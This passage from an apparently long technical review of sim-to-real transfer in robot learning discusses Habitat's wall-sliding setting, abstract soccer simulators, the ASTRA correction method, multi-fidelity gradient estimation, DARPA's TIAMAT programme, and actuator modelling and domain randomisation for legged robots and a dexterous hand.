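| Depth | none | on | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | half | off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | full | off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | none | on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
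| Colour | half | off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | full | off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | none | on | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The tuned figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the group chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room. With only nine policies, the usual approximation also gives a wide 95% interval around the correlation of 0.844, from about 0.4 to 0.97. Still, the improvement has a known mechanism, which makes it more believable than a correlation found by search alone.

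The table gives weaker support to Kadian and colleagues' claim that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. On the real robot, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. This comparison is imperfect because the policies trained with sliding also trained without movement errors, and the room was fairly simple. In a larger set of scanned homes and offices, simulated with sliding off, the policies trained with sliding averaged 0.34 and the others 0.46. In this study, sliding more clearly harmed the simulator's usefulness for testing policies than for training them.

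### How a simulator can pick the wrong policy

Two invented policies are each tested on 100 routes in a simulator with sliding. The careful one keeps away from walls but sometimes gets lost. It reaches the goal on 90 routes and touches a wall on 4 of those. The other cuts corners. It reaches the goal on 98 routes and touches a wall on 40 of those. If the real robot stops at the first contact and never gets free, the careful policy succeeds on 86 routes and the corner-cutter on 58. The corner-cutter therefore scores 8 points higher than the careful policy in the simulator but 28 points lower in reality.

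Further training in this simulator could widen the gap. If the corner-cutter learned to slide on 60 routes and so reached the goal on 99, its simulated score would rise by one point, but its real score would fall to 39.

The table contains a milder case. Among the policies that used estimated depth, the one trained with sliding scored 0.80 in the simulator with sliding, compared with 0.75 for the one trained with full movement errors. On the robot, the first scored 0.58 and the second 0.66. When sliding was turned off in the simulator, the ranking there matched the ranking on the robot.

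### Realistic and predictive simulators

A simulator is realistic if it resembles the real world, and predictive if the policies that do better in it also do better in the real world. Kadian and colleagues argue that researchers should judge simulators mainly by how predictive they are. A predictive simulator lets researchers compare many designs without running each one on a robot.

The results for movement errors suggest that the best simulator for testing may differ from the best one for training. Kadian and colleagues had a model of the real LoCoBot's movement errors, based on motion-capture measurements. The simulator predicted real-world results best without these errors, although adding them should have made it more realistic. They suspect that the error model did not match conditions in the room. Yet with each of the three inputs, the policy trained with full errors did better on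 the real robot than the one trained with half.

A predictive simulator still needs some detail. When the group deleted 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces, the correlation fell by 23%.

Correlation does not change if the simulator adds the same amount to every score. In the invented example, a crude simulator that gave the careful policy 95 and the corner-cutter 70 would rank them correctly but understate how often both fail. The correlation also applies only to policies similar to those tested. If a later policy exploits a new flaw in the simulator, its simulated score may be misleading even if the earlier correlation was high.

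Researchers now use the idea well beyond navigation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives more weight to whether a simulator preserves policies' ranking and patterns of failure than to whether it matches their success rates. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a collection of simulated environments, reports a correlation of 0.96 between results on simulated picking tasks and results on 752 real ones.

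### The setting that stayed on

The competition's organisers turned sliding off the next year (AI Habitat, *Habitat Challenge 2020*, 2020). The best entry reached the goal in 28% of episodes, whereas the agents that Wijmans and colleagues had trained under the 2019 rules failed in about one episode in a thousand. Turning sliding off cannot explain all of this difference, because the organisers had also removed the agent's position sensor and added errors to its movements and cameras.

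Sliding remained the default in Habitat itself. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, came across the consequences while studying a task in which the agent receives a photograph taken at the goal instead of coordinates. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn to compare the photograph with its own view through reinforcement learning alone. Results from FGPrompt, a system with a small network, seemed to show that it could. FGPrompt's reported success rate was 92%, close to the 94% of DEBiT, a larger system whose vision network was first trained to estimate the relative positions of two cameras.

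Monaci and colleagues checked the settings in six published codebases. Five turned sliding off, and FGPrompt's left it on, which the researchers confirmed by running the code. They then trained FGPrompt's design and DEBiT under identical conditions. With sliding on in training and testing, FGPrompt's design succeeded in 83.6% of episodes and DEBiT in 90.5%. With sliding off in both, the figures were 31.7% and 81.7%. The gap grew from 7 to 50 percentage points, and most of the apparent success of FGPrompt's small network had depended on the setting.

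Training with sliding can still help a policy that must later move without it. Monaci and colleagues trained the FGPrompt-style policy with sliding and tested it without. It succeeded in 54.6% of episodes, compared with 31.7% for the policy trained without sliding. A further 100 million training steps without sliding raised its success rate to 65.7%. They think that an untrained policy that cannot slide keeps getting stuck and rarely sees the goal, so it gets little practice at recognising it. Training with sliding was a handicap for DEBiT, which had already learned to compare images. It succeeded in 59.5% of episodes without sliding, or 79.6% after further training, compared with 81.7% when it trained without sliding from the start. An unrealistic rule can therefore serve as an easier first stage, as *Too Much of a Good Thing* proposes for idealised simulators, provided that training continues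 under the stricter rule. All these tests took place in simulation.

The sliding default also affects robots that follow written directions. R2R-CE, a standard benchmark for this task, still allows sliding, according to *MATCH* (2026). In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published agents on R2R-CE with sliding on and off, without retraining them. Turning sliding off lowered the agents' success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav's rate fell from 67.5% to 31.4%, which moved it from first place to third. Only three of the papers they surveyed stated which setting they had used.

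Sliding also hid collisions. With sliding on, each agent touched an obstacle in 38.5% to 56.8% of its successful episodes. Some programs detect a collision by checking whether the agent failed to move. This check missed the contact in 78% to 88% of the episodes that had any, because a sliding agent still moves.

Much of the lost success came from agents that kept pushing against the same obstacle. Pham and colleagues added a small program that records where a forward move has failed, checks the depth image for obstacles and turns the agent away. With sliding still off, the program raised OmniNav's success from 31.4% to 60.7% without retraining. OmniNav could evidently find its way on most routes but often could not get free after a collision without help. Pham and colleagues did not test the program on a physical robot.

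## Robot soccer and a maze: choosing which details to keep and correcting the rest

Turning off sliding made Habitat both more realistic and better at predicting real performance. In robot soccer, realism helped with some details and hurt with others. In *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, Labiosa and Hanna (2025) trained pairs of soccer robots in a simulator where each robot is a rectangle. The robots played best on a real field after training with rectangles that moved at a realistic speed but were about four times too large. Hanna and other colleagues also tried keeping the simulator crude and learning a correction from recordings of a real robot.

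### A field of rectangles

Labiosa and Hanna used the NAO humanoid with software from B-Human, a team that has won the RoboCup robot soccer competition. The software finds the ball, estimates where the robot is on the field and turns velocity commands into steps. They trained a policy to replace only the part of the software that decides what to do. The policy receives the positions of the ball, the teammate and any opponent relative to the robot, and chooses forward, sideways and turning speeds, as well as whether to kick or stand still.

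The simulator, AbstractSim, does not model legs, gait or momentum. At every step, a robot moves exactly as the policy commands, and robots do not collide with each other. When a robot touches the ball, the ball leaves at a fixed speed and slows at a fixed rate. AbstractSim runs 30 times as fast as SimRobot, B-Human's detailed simulator, and was much easier to build.

In the first version of AbstractSim, the robots failed to learn teamwork, and they even failed to learn to play alone. Labiosa and Hanna then changed the simulator in three ways:

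- They made the robots' speed more realistic. The rectangles had been moving and turning faster than real NAOs, so they slowed them down.
- They made other details less realistic. They enlarged the robots to about four times their real size, halved the size of the goal and let kicks happen instantly, although a real NAO needs about a second.
- They added random noise to the ball's motion after a push. Kicks stayed exact, because B-Human's kick is precise while a real push sends the ball off unpredictably.

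### What each change did on the field

To find out which changes mattered, Labiosa and Hanna undid them one at a time, retrained, and tested the results on two real NAOs. The robots played one task on an empty field and another against a third robot that stood still as a defender. Each task had three starting positions, chosen so that the robots would do better if they cooperated. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

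| Starting position | All changes | Robots too fast | Realistic robot size | No contact noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field, 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Empty field, 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Empty field, 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Defender, 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Defender, 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Defender, 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Total of 60 | 50 | 37 | 31 | 17 |

Ten trials can establish only large differences. If two policies were equally good, a result of 9 against 1 or 9 against 2 would occur less than 1% of the time, but 9 against 7 could easily be chance. Labiosa and Hanna do not report how often they repeated the training, so luck in training may account for part of any difference.

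The contact noise had the largest effect. Without it, the ball in AbstractSim always responds to a push the same way, and the robots learned to exploit this by pushing the ball to score. In all the real trials of policies trained without the noise, the robots kicked the ball only once. Adding noise to pushes made kicking the more dependable choice in training, as it is on the field. Labiosa and Hanna write that the policies trained without noise failed nine times out of ten in both tasks, but this is true only of the first starting position in each. From the second position on the empty field, the same policies scored nine times out of ten.

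Noise did not help everywhere. When Labiosa and Hanna also added noise to the positions the robots observed in training, results in the detailed simulator got worse. With a defender on the field, success rates at the three starting positions fell from 84%, 79% and 80% to 12%, 13% and 46%. They think B-Human's software already locates the robot well enough, so the extra noise only made it harder to learn where the ball was.

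The robots' speed during training had to be about right. The policy trained with robots that were too fast failed all ten trials from the first defender position, kicking the ball out of bounds every time. Policies trained with robots that were too slow hardly ever scored against the defender in the detailed simulator, with success rates of 0%, 4% and 0%.

### Why oversized robots learned better

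Early in training, the robots move almost at random. They can learn about passing and shooting only from moments when one of them touches the ball, and a wide robot hits the ball by accident more often than a narrow one. Labiosa and Hanna observed that with too much realism, the robots could learn individual play but rarely experienced situations in which a teammate mattered. Without that experience, they could not learn teamwork. The larger bodies probably helped mainly by making contact with the ball easier.

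Labiosa and Hanna suggest another reason, that robots trained with large bodies learned to keep their distance from the defender. The real trials give this little support. With a defender on the field, policies trained at realistic size scored in 21 of 30 trials, and those trained with larger bodies scored in 23. The difference was much larger on the empty field, where they scored in 10 and 27. In the detailed simulator, though, training at realistic size did more harm when a defender was present. The larger bodies therefore do seem to help, but the reason is less certain.

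The instant kick also made learning easier. When the simulated kick took a realistic amount of time, the robots had trouble learning to kick and pushed the ball instead. From the third position on the empty field, success in the detailed simulator fell from 97% to 11%. Halving the goal was meant to force the robots to aim more precisely. Restoring its real size lowered success only slightly on the empty field, but with a defender success fell to 13%, 20% and 53%.

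The instant kick is a riskier inaccuracy than the halved goal. A shot that is good enough for a small goal is also good enough for a large one, but a real opponent could take the ball during the second that the simulator leaves out. The tests could not reveal this problem because the defender never moved. Labiosa and Hanna chose all the changes by hand for this task, and they name play against active opponents as future work.

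### Against B-Human's own players

The learned policies replaced decision-making software that B-Human had tuned extensively. Labiosa and Hanna compared the two only in the detailed simulator, with 100 trials from each starting position. On the empty field, both succeeded in about 95% of trials. With a defender, the learned policy succeeded in 81% of trials on average and B-Human's software in 87%. The learned policy was better from the first defender position (84% against 69%) and worse from the other two.

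Labiosa and Hanna describe the learned policy and B-Human's players as performing at a similar level. That is fair for success rates, but B-Human's players scored faster from all six positions. From the second defender position, they averaged about 14 seconds, compared with about 35 for the learned policy. Labiosa and Hanna also note that the competition is harder than these scenarios, and they do not claim that their policies alone would match a competition team.

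How much this comparison shows about real robots depends on how well SimRobot predicts their results. Labiosa and Hanna say it closely matches the performance of their policies. Averaged over all six positions, the SimRobot results put the four training conditions in the table in the same order as the real trials do. The agreement is weaker at individual positions. The correlation over the 24 combinations of condition and position is about 0.54, though some of the disagreement must come from having only ten real trials for each. From the second defender position, for example, the policy trained without contact noise succeeded in 89% of trials in SimRobot and the full method in 79%, but on the field the policy trained without contact noise scored in 3 of 10 trials and the full method scored in all ten.

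### A competition team trained in two simulators

AbstractSim was originally a tool for winning soccer matches. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang et al., 2024) describes the team that used it at RoboCup 2024. The team entered the Challenge Shield, the less competitive of two divisions for NAO robots, with five robots on each side. It won the division with seven wins in eight games, scoring 39 goals and conceding 7. Like the later study, the team relied on B-Human's software for seeing and walking.

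Labiosa and colleagues divided the game among four policies and wrote rules for switching between them. One policy positioned a robot when a teammate was closer to the ball, one contested the ball with an opponent, and one handled ordinary midfield play. The fourth took over near the opposing goal. They trained this last policy in SimRobot because they expected it to need precise ball control. Training over the whole field in SimRobot would have taken weeks for a single robot.

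They tested this choice by training another near-goal policy in AbstractSim.

| Opponents | Trained in | Goals on real robots (of 10) | Goals in SimRobot (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | AbstractSim | 7 | 77 |
| Goalkeeper | SimRobot | 9 | 62 |
| Goalkeeper and defender | AbstractSim | 4 | 62 |
| Goalkeeper and defender | SimRobot | 9 | 60 |

On the real robots, the policy from the detailed simulator scored 18 times in 20 and the one from AbstractSim 11 times. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Truong and colleagues found the opposite for navigation, perhaps because the tasks involve different amounts of contact. A robot crossing a lobby tries not to touch anything, while a striker has to kick the ball, and the direction of the shot depends on how the foot meets it.

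The policy trained in SimRobot learned to bump the ball towards the goal with small sideways steps, which was more efficient than kicking. In AbstractSim without contact noise, pushing the ball was an exploit that failed on real robots, but much the same behaviour became useful when the simulator modelled contact better.

The simulated results are harder to explain. In SimRobot, the policy trained there did no better than the one trained in AbstractSim, and against a goalkeeper alone it did worse. It also did better on the real robots than in SimRobot. Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the AbstractSim policy does well in simulation but fails to generalise. Whatever the reason, testing only in SimRobot, the detailed simulator, would have led the team to choose the wrong policy.

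The policies also differed in how much they left to B-Human's software. The midfield policy chose only the angle of a kick, and an existing skill walked to the ball and kicked it. This was fast across open field but clumsy near an opponent. In a test of getting the ball past an opposing robot, setting the walking speed succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, while setting a target position succeeded in 1. A coarser action can remove a choice that the task requires, even if the low-level controller carries out the action well.

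### A correction that depends on history

Labiosa and Hanna adjusted their simulator by hand. Deng and colleagues instead developed ASTRA, a method that uses recorded data from the robot to learn how far the abstract simulator's prediction differs from what the robot does. ASTRA then corrects the prediction by that difference at every step of training.

Suppose a command moves the simulated NAO ten centimetres forward. The real robot also moves ten centimetres when it is steady, which is 80% of the time, but only five when it is unsteady. A correction that depends only on the current position, velocity and command must predict the same distance in both cases. If it minimises squared error, it will predict nine centimetres, a distance the robot never moves.

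A correction that uses earlier states and commands can do better. It can predict that the robot will move about five centimetres if it has just turned sharply and about ten otherwise. The policy also needs a memory to determine when to slow down.

Deng and colleagues collect data by running the robot and recording each state, action, reward and next state. For each recorded step, they set the abstract simulator to the corresponding abstract state, give it the same action and record the state it moves to. Each step therefore gives them a simulated and a real outcome from the same starting point.

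### ASTRA's three losses

A recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory at every step, condenses the history of abstract states and actions into a list of numbers, z. Three other parts of the network make predictions from z, and training reduces their errors, or losses, together. Below, a is the action and r is the reward the robot received.

The correction loss is the part that repairs the simulator:

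Σ ‖f(z, a, s_sim) − s_real‖².

Here s_sim is the next state according to the abstract simulator, and s_real is the next state the robot reached, after the abstraction map reduces it to the same variables. The function f learns to move the simulator's prediction towards the real outcome.

This loss treats every centimetre alike. In a maze, however, a centimetre next to a wall can mean a collision, while in the middle of a corridor it makes no difference. A network that only minimises the average squared error may discard information that matters in a few important places. The reward loss counters this:

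Σ (R(z, a) − r)².

To predict the reward R accurately, z has to retain whatever distinguishes a good outcome from a bad one.

The transition loss requires z to be enough for predicting its own next value. From z and a, the network predicts a normal distribution for the next z, with mean m and variance v. The loss is

−Σ log N(z_next; m, v),

where N is the density of that distribution. The loss is high if the next z falls far from the predicted mean, and also if the network hedges with a very wide distribution. If the prediction is good, knowing more of the past adds little to z, so z behaves approximately like a state in a Markov decision process. On its own, this loss has a useless solution, in which z never changes and is therefore easy to predict. The other two losses rule this out, because a constant z would tell the network nothing about rewards or movement.

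The total loss is a weighted sum of the three. Once the network is trained, the policy learns in the corrected simulator. At each step, the policy chooses an action based on z, the abstract simulator computes the next state, and f corrects that state before the simulation continues. The reward comes from the learned predictor R.

On the real robot, a second network computes z from the robot's history of states. Deng and colleagues keep the first network fixed and train the second so that its values of z change over time with the same distribution as in the corrected simulator.

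### The maze and the ball

In the first real test, a NAO had to walk through a maze to a goal zone with a radius of 30 centimetres without touching a wall. In the second, it had to kick a ball into a goal within 30 seconds. The abstract simulator for both treats the robot as a point, with simplified physics for the ball. Deng and colleagues compared ASTRA with seven alternatives:

- Direct transfer uses the policy from the uncorrected simulator.
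- Simple randomisation adds noise to the robot's actions in training and rescales them by up to 10%.
- COMPASS, a stronger form of domain randomisation, also varies friction, foot slip, position errors and timing in the maze, and the ball's motion in the kicking task.
- Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) estimates physical parameters from recent experience while the robot is running.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns a policy from recorded real data without a simulator.
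- Fine-tuning uses IQL to adjust the policy from direct transfer.
- Neural-augmented simulation (NAS) corrects the simulator with a recurrent network, as ASTRA does, but with only the correction loss.

The table gives the average and standard deviation over three training runs per method, each tested in 20 trials.

| Method | Maze success (%) | Distance walked in successful maze runs (m) | Ball-kicking success (%) |
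|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 27 ± 21 | 10.91 | 7 ± 3 |
| Simple randomisation | 33 ± 31 | 9.30 | 12 ± 4 |
| COMPASS | 50 ± 8 | 12.70 | 40 ± 25 |
| RMA | 51 ± 17 | 10.33 | 10 ± 1 |
| IQL | 17 ± 14 | 9.77 | 5 ± 3 |
| Fine-tuning with IQL | 31 ± 10 | 10.72 | 8 ± 1 |
| NAS | 53 ± 6 | 12.41 | 37 ± 22 |
| ASTRA | 73 ± 5 | 12.33 | 56 ± 5 |

The robot walked about a metre and a half farther with ASTRA's policies than with directly transferred ones, and succeeded far more often. The difference in distance suggests that the uncorrected policies failed by cutting corners. They were trained on a point, which can turn a corner arbitrarily tightly, but a walking robot that tries this hits the wall.

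The comparison with simple randomisation (33% against ASTRA's 73%) overstates the correction's value, because COMPASS reached 50% in the maze without learning a correction from the robot's data. NAS, which has the history-based correction but not the two additional losses, reached 53%. ASTRA's lead over both in the maze is large compared with the variation between training runs. In the kicking task, ASTRA's results were much more consistent than those of COMPASS and NAS, which varied so much that three runs are too few to show that ASTRA is better on average.

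Deng and colleagues tested the losses separately in simulation, transferring from a moving point to a four-legged robot in a long maze. Over ten training runs, the full method succeeded in 40% of trials. Success fell to 35% without the transition loss, 29% without the reward loss and 27% with the correction loss alone. The reward loss therefore contributed most, and the transition loss added little without it.

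The learned correction also tolerated some change in the robot. Deng and colleagues lengthened the four-legged robot's leg segments by a quarter and tested it in a simpler maze without retraining. ASTRA's policy succeeded in 65% of trials, compared with 21% for the directly transferred policy.

### What a correction cannot repair

ASTRA requires the designer to know the abstraction map, which is harder when the policy works directly from camera images. Deng and colleagues name this as a limitation.

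The method also needs data from the real robot. For the NAO maze, the group recorded 50 runs and turned them into 200 by rotating and shifting them. For the kicking task, they recorded 200 runs under a random policy. The results for IQL suggest that such data could improve a simulator but was not enough to learn either task directly. In the simulated maze, most of the benefit came from the first 150 runs, and the next 150 raised the success rate by less than 10%.

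A random policy cannot always supply useful data. In a test with a simulated humanoid, random actions made the robot fall at once, so Deng and colleagues had to collect data with a walking policy that already partly worked. A new robot may not have such a policy. A correction is most reliable in situations like those in its data, but a policy that trains in the corrected simulator may learn behavior that leads to different situations.

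Deng and colleagues also used the humanoid to test how much detail a simulator can leave out. The most abstract simulator treated the upper body as one rigid piece and omitted the arms, the trunk and the centre of mass. Policies trained there without a correction, even with randomisation, lasted at most 63 time steps on the full humanoid. ASTRA's policies stayed up longest, but all methods became more stable when the simulator kept every joint's position and velocity. The researchers conclude that keeping the essential information works best, and that their correction is most useful when the abstraction is severe.

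Deng and colleagues add that history may not be enough if the abstraction removes too much detail. A hidden variable can be inferred only after it has affected something that the abstract state records. For example, a sharp turn is a sign that a robot may be unsteady, but its past positions and velocities can't reveal a wet patch of floor that it has not yet reached. They leave open how to tell in advance whether an abstraction is too severe.

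### Correcting the training signal instead

A small amount of real data can also correct what the policy learns from the simulator, without changing the simulator. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) does this for policy gradient methods, which use sampled runs to estimate how to change the policy's parameters to increase its return. An estimate from only a few real runs is very noisy.

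The method gives each real run a simulated twin, which starts in the same state and uses the same random numbers when choosing actions. Let X_real and X_sim be the quantities calculated from the two runs, and let M_sim be the average of X_sim over many cheap simulated runs. The method replaces X_real with

X_real + c·(X_sim − M_sim).

The term in brackets averages zero, however wrong the simulator is, so it adds no systematic error. If X_real and X_sim tend to be high or low together, a suitable c also cancels some of the noise. With the best c and an accurate M_sim, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the twins. At ρ = 0.9, the variance is 0.19 of its original value, so about a fifth as many real runs give the same precision. If the twins are uncorrelated, the best c is zero and the simulator has no effect on the estimate.

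In tests on simulated robots, the method held up better than the alternatives when the crude simulator's data were harmful. It could even work when the crude simulator's rewards ran opposite to the real ones, because a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one. The simulator must be able to start from a recorded real state, as *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states. The method's advantage over ASTRA is that a bad simulator cannot mislead the policy on average, but it needs new real runs throughout training because the estimate has to describe the current policy.

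### Many crude simulators instead of one good one

The methods so far start from one abstract simulator. The US defence research agency DARPA is funding a programme, Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT), on the idea that several would be better. *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) gives the programme's hypothesis that training in a variety of crude simulators, plus a limited amount of training in detailed ones, leads to rapid transfer to the real world if the simulators share the same underlying concepts.

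A door is an example of a shared concept. Doors look different and open in different ways, but they all let a robot into a room. A policy that learned this in many simplified worlds might adapt quickly to a new kind of door, while one trained in a single detailed world might depend on how that world's doors look and move. DARPA announced the programme in *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), where programme manager Alvaro Velasquez argued that simulating everything in high fidelity makes an agent overfit to the simulator's dynamics. The programme aims to transfer a policy to a new robot or environment within a day, instead of the weeks or months that DARPA says traditional methods take.

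The programme has two 18-month phases, each with a competition. In the first, teams work with several basic simulators and then have an hour to adapt to unfamiliar simulated surroundings. In the second, they use a real Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot from the *EIDA* trials, and have eight hours to practise on the terrain. A separate challenge involves autonomous racing cars. The planned measures include how long a team needs to adapt and how accurately its robot finds requested objects.

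Noorani and colleagues cite the Spot experiment as evidence that policies overfit to simulated physics. The experiment supports that part of the argument, subject to the reservations about training experience described above. It does not show that variety helps, because each policy trained in only one simulator.

Results testing the whole hypothesis do not seem to be public yet. Teams had to submit proposals by December 2023, so the first phase has probably ended. But in August 2026 DARPA's programme page, *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, still gave only the hypothesis and the plan. Some TIAMAT-funded research has appeared, such as *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), but that paper is about software that helps a person control a robot remotely.

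The closest test of variety comes from outside the programme and uses detailed simulators. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to imitate 14 recorded movements in three physics engines at once. They then tested the policy in a fourth engine, MuJoCo, where its success rate was 52.8% better than that of a policy trained only in IsaacSim. The policy also ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training.

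Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any one of them. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than the best single simulator, which is not always true. Suppose one simulator is wrong by three centimetres on turns and exact on straight lines, while another is the reverse. Choosing between them at random at each step gives an average error of 1.5 centimetres on both, so the worst case improves. If both simulators are wrong by three centimetres on turns, mixing them does not reduce the average error on turns.

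This matters more for crude simulators than for detailed ones. Physics engines differ in how they compute contacts, so their errors may partly offset each other. Ten abstract simulators that all treat a walking robot as a point omit the same details, however much their mazes, goals and rules vary. A policy trained in them might still learn to plan routes in unfamiliar buildings, but it could not learn when the robot is about to fall, because none of them contains that information.

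## Legs and hands: tasks in which the physical detail is the task

A robot that crosses a lobby or plays soccer can rely on existing software for balance. But a policy that has to keep the robot upright itself, or turn an object between a robot hand's fingers, cannot learn this in a simulator without forces and contacts. For these tasks, researchers have to choose which parts of the physics to model accurately and how to handle the parts that nobody can model well.

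### A learned model of the motor

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Each policy sets target positions for the robot's 12 joints. ANYmal has stiff links and good bearings, so a physics engine can compute its motion well given the torque at each joint. The torque is harder to predict because each joint has a spring between motor and leg, and because communication delays, friction and the motor's control software also affect how the joint responds to a command.

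The group compared three models of this process. The ideal model assumes the motor delivers any commanded torque instantly. The analytical model runs the motor's real control code with measured and hand-tuned values for delay, damping and friction. The actuator network is a small neural network trained on recordings of the real motors.

Policies trained with the ideal or the analytical model could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. The robot's legs shook violently, even though Hwangbo and colleagues had tuned the analytical model for more than a week. They think badly modelled delays were probably to blame. If a leg swings back and forth ten times a second, a correction that arrives 50 milliseconds late pushes the leg in the direction it is already moving. Training without delays does not teach a policy to avoid fast, strong corrections.

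To collect data for the actuator network, the robot moved its feet in waves of varying size and frequency while the researchers pushed it by hand. This produced more than a million samples in less than four minutes, because the researchers recorded data from all 12 identical motors at once, 400 times a second. The network takes a joint's current velocity and distance from its target position, along with the same two values from 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier, and outputs a torque. The earlier values make up for quantities the robot cannot measure, such as the speed of the motor behind the spring.

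On movements produced by the trained policies, the actuator network's average torque error was 0.97 newton metres, compared with 5.74 for the ideal model. The ideal model's error was large relative to the torque the robot used, which averaged 8.23 newton metres in one walking test.

With the actuator network, ANYmal followed velocity commands with an average error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best earlier controller. A second policy made the robot run at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record, and a third got it back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested. Training slightly varied the robot's masses and dimensions with all three motor models, so the policies trained without the actuator network must have fallen because of their motor models.

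The actuator network is itself an abstraction. It models only the relation between a joint's recent motion and its torque, with no explicit spring, electric current or control code. An earlier analytical model of such a motor had nearly a hundred parameters. The actuator is a good place to simplify because ANYmal can measure both the motion and the torque, and the physics engine is reliable once it has the torque. Simplifying further by moving the body directly, as in the Spot experiment, would have removed what the policy had to learn.

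The model did not have to match one particular motor exactly. The policies kept working through more than three months of heavy use, even after the group installed a drive with a spring three times as stiff. But the method assumes that each motor acts independently. Hwangbo and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail for hydraulic joints that share a pressure reservoir.

The walking policy takes velocity commands, so it could serve as the low-level controller for a navigation policy trained without simulated legs. Someone still has to solve the detailed problem of controlling the legs first, by training or by conventional engineering.

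### Where else simulators go wrong

Motors are only one source of error. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap into many separate gaps, each with its own symptoms. The table lists some of the gaps that matter for legs and hands.

| Part of the system | Common assumption in simulators | Possible result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Torque follows the command instantly and in proportion | Jerky, delayed or unstable movement |
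| Low-level control | Commands reach the motor unchanged | Hidden filters and limits alter the movement |
| Power electronics | No delay and unlimited precision | Jitter, or no response near zero speed |
| Contact | Simple shapes and simple friction | Slipping and failed grasps |
| Sensors | Random noise of constant size | Failures when noise depends on motion, temperature or surfaces |
| Time steps | Errors from discrete steps are negligible | Errors build up over long tasks |
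| Wear and heat | Parts never change | Drift and vibration |
| Communication | No delays or lost messages | Freezing or jerky fallback movements |
| Safety systems | None | Interventions that the policy never met in training |

The actuator network covers the first three rows together, because it learns whatever happens between command and torque. Contact is harder to isolate this way. The force between a finger and an object depends on the shape, surface and motion of both, and it changes abruptly when the finger starts to slip.

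### A block in a robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another without dropping it. The task consists almost entirely of contact between the hand and the block. Tendons move the hand's 24 joints. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one rotation or completed 50 rotations.

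The simulator used MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics, but it was still crude. It applied torques directly to the joints, with no tendons, and treated soft contacts as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues also withheld the hand's touch-sensor readings from the policy, which instead received the positions of the fingertips and the block from a tracking system. The touch sensors measure fluid pressure in the fingertips, which also varies with temperature and air pressure. The simulator could easily compute whether a finger was touching the block, but not what the sensor would read, so leaving the readings out was safer than training on inaccurate ones.

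For the physics that remained, the group relied on domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new values for these properties:

| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 0.95 to 1.05 times the standard value |
| Mass of the object and the hand's parts | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Damping in the joints | 0.3 to 3 times |
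| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
| Joint limits | Random shifts on a scale of 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, in each direction | Random shifts on a scale of 0.4 metres per second squared |

They also added rough versions of effects the engine did not model, including delays, play in the joints, motor noise, tracking markers that briefly froze, and small random pushes on the block.

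To find out what mattered, the group trained five policies with different parts of this treatment and ran ten trials of each on the real hand. They alternated between the policies in case the hand changed during the tests.

| Training | Median rotations | Mean rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 13 | 18.8 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No randomised physics | 2 | 3.5 |
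| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| None of these | 0 | 1.1 |

Removing the added effects did as much harm as removing the randomised physics. By a rank test, differences as large as these two would arise by chance only about 1% to 2% of the time. But each condition had only one policy, so luck in training could have contributed. The effect of observation noise is unclear in this test, which the group attributes to the tracking system's high precision. When the policy relied on cameras for the block's position, leaving out the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

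The policy also needed memory. With it, the median on the real hand was 13, while two versions without memory in the policy reached 3.5 and 3. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, whether the block was larger or smaller than average could be predicted from its memory in 80% of cases. The policy had evidently learned to adjust to the particular block and hand. OpenAI had seen something similar in an earlier project, where a robot pushed a hockey puck in a simulator with 95 randomised properties. Networks without memory failed at that task.

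All this made training take much longer. Without randomisation, the policy learned to turn the simulated block in about 3 years of simulated experience. With full randomisation, it needed about 100 years to do as well. The computing time rose from 1.5 hours to 50.

Even with the best treatment, the median was 50 rotations in simulation and only 13 on the real hand. In some trials, an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not include. The group also tried a ball, but managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest this was either because they had not randomised any properties of rolling or because rolling objects are more sensitive to imperfections such as the screw holes.

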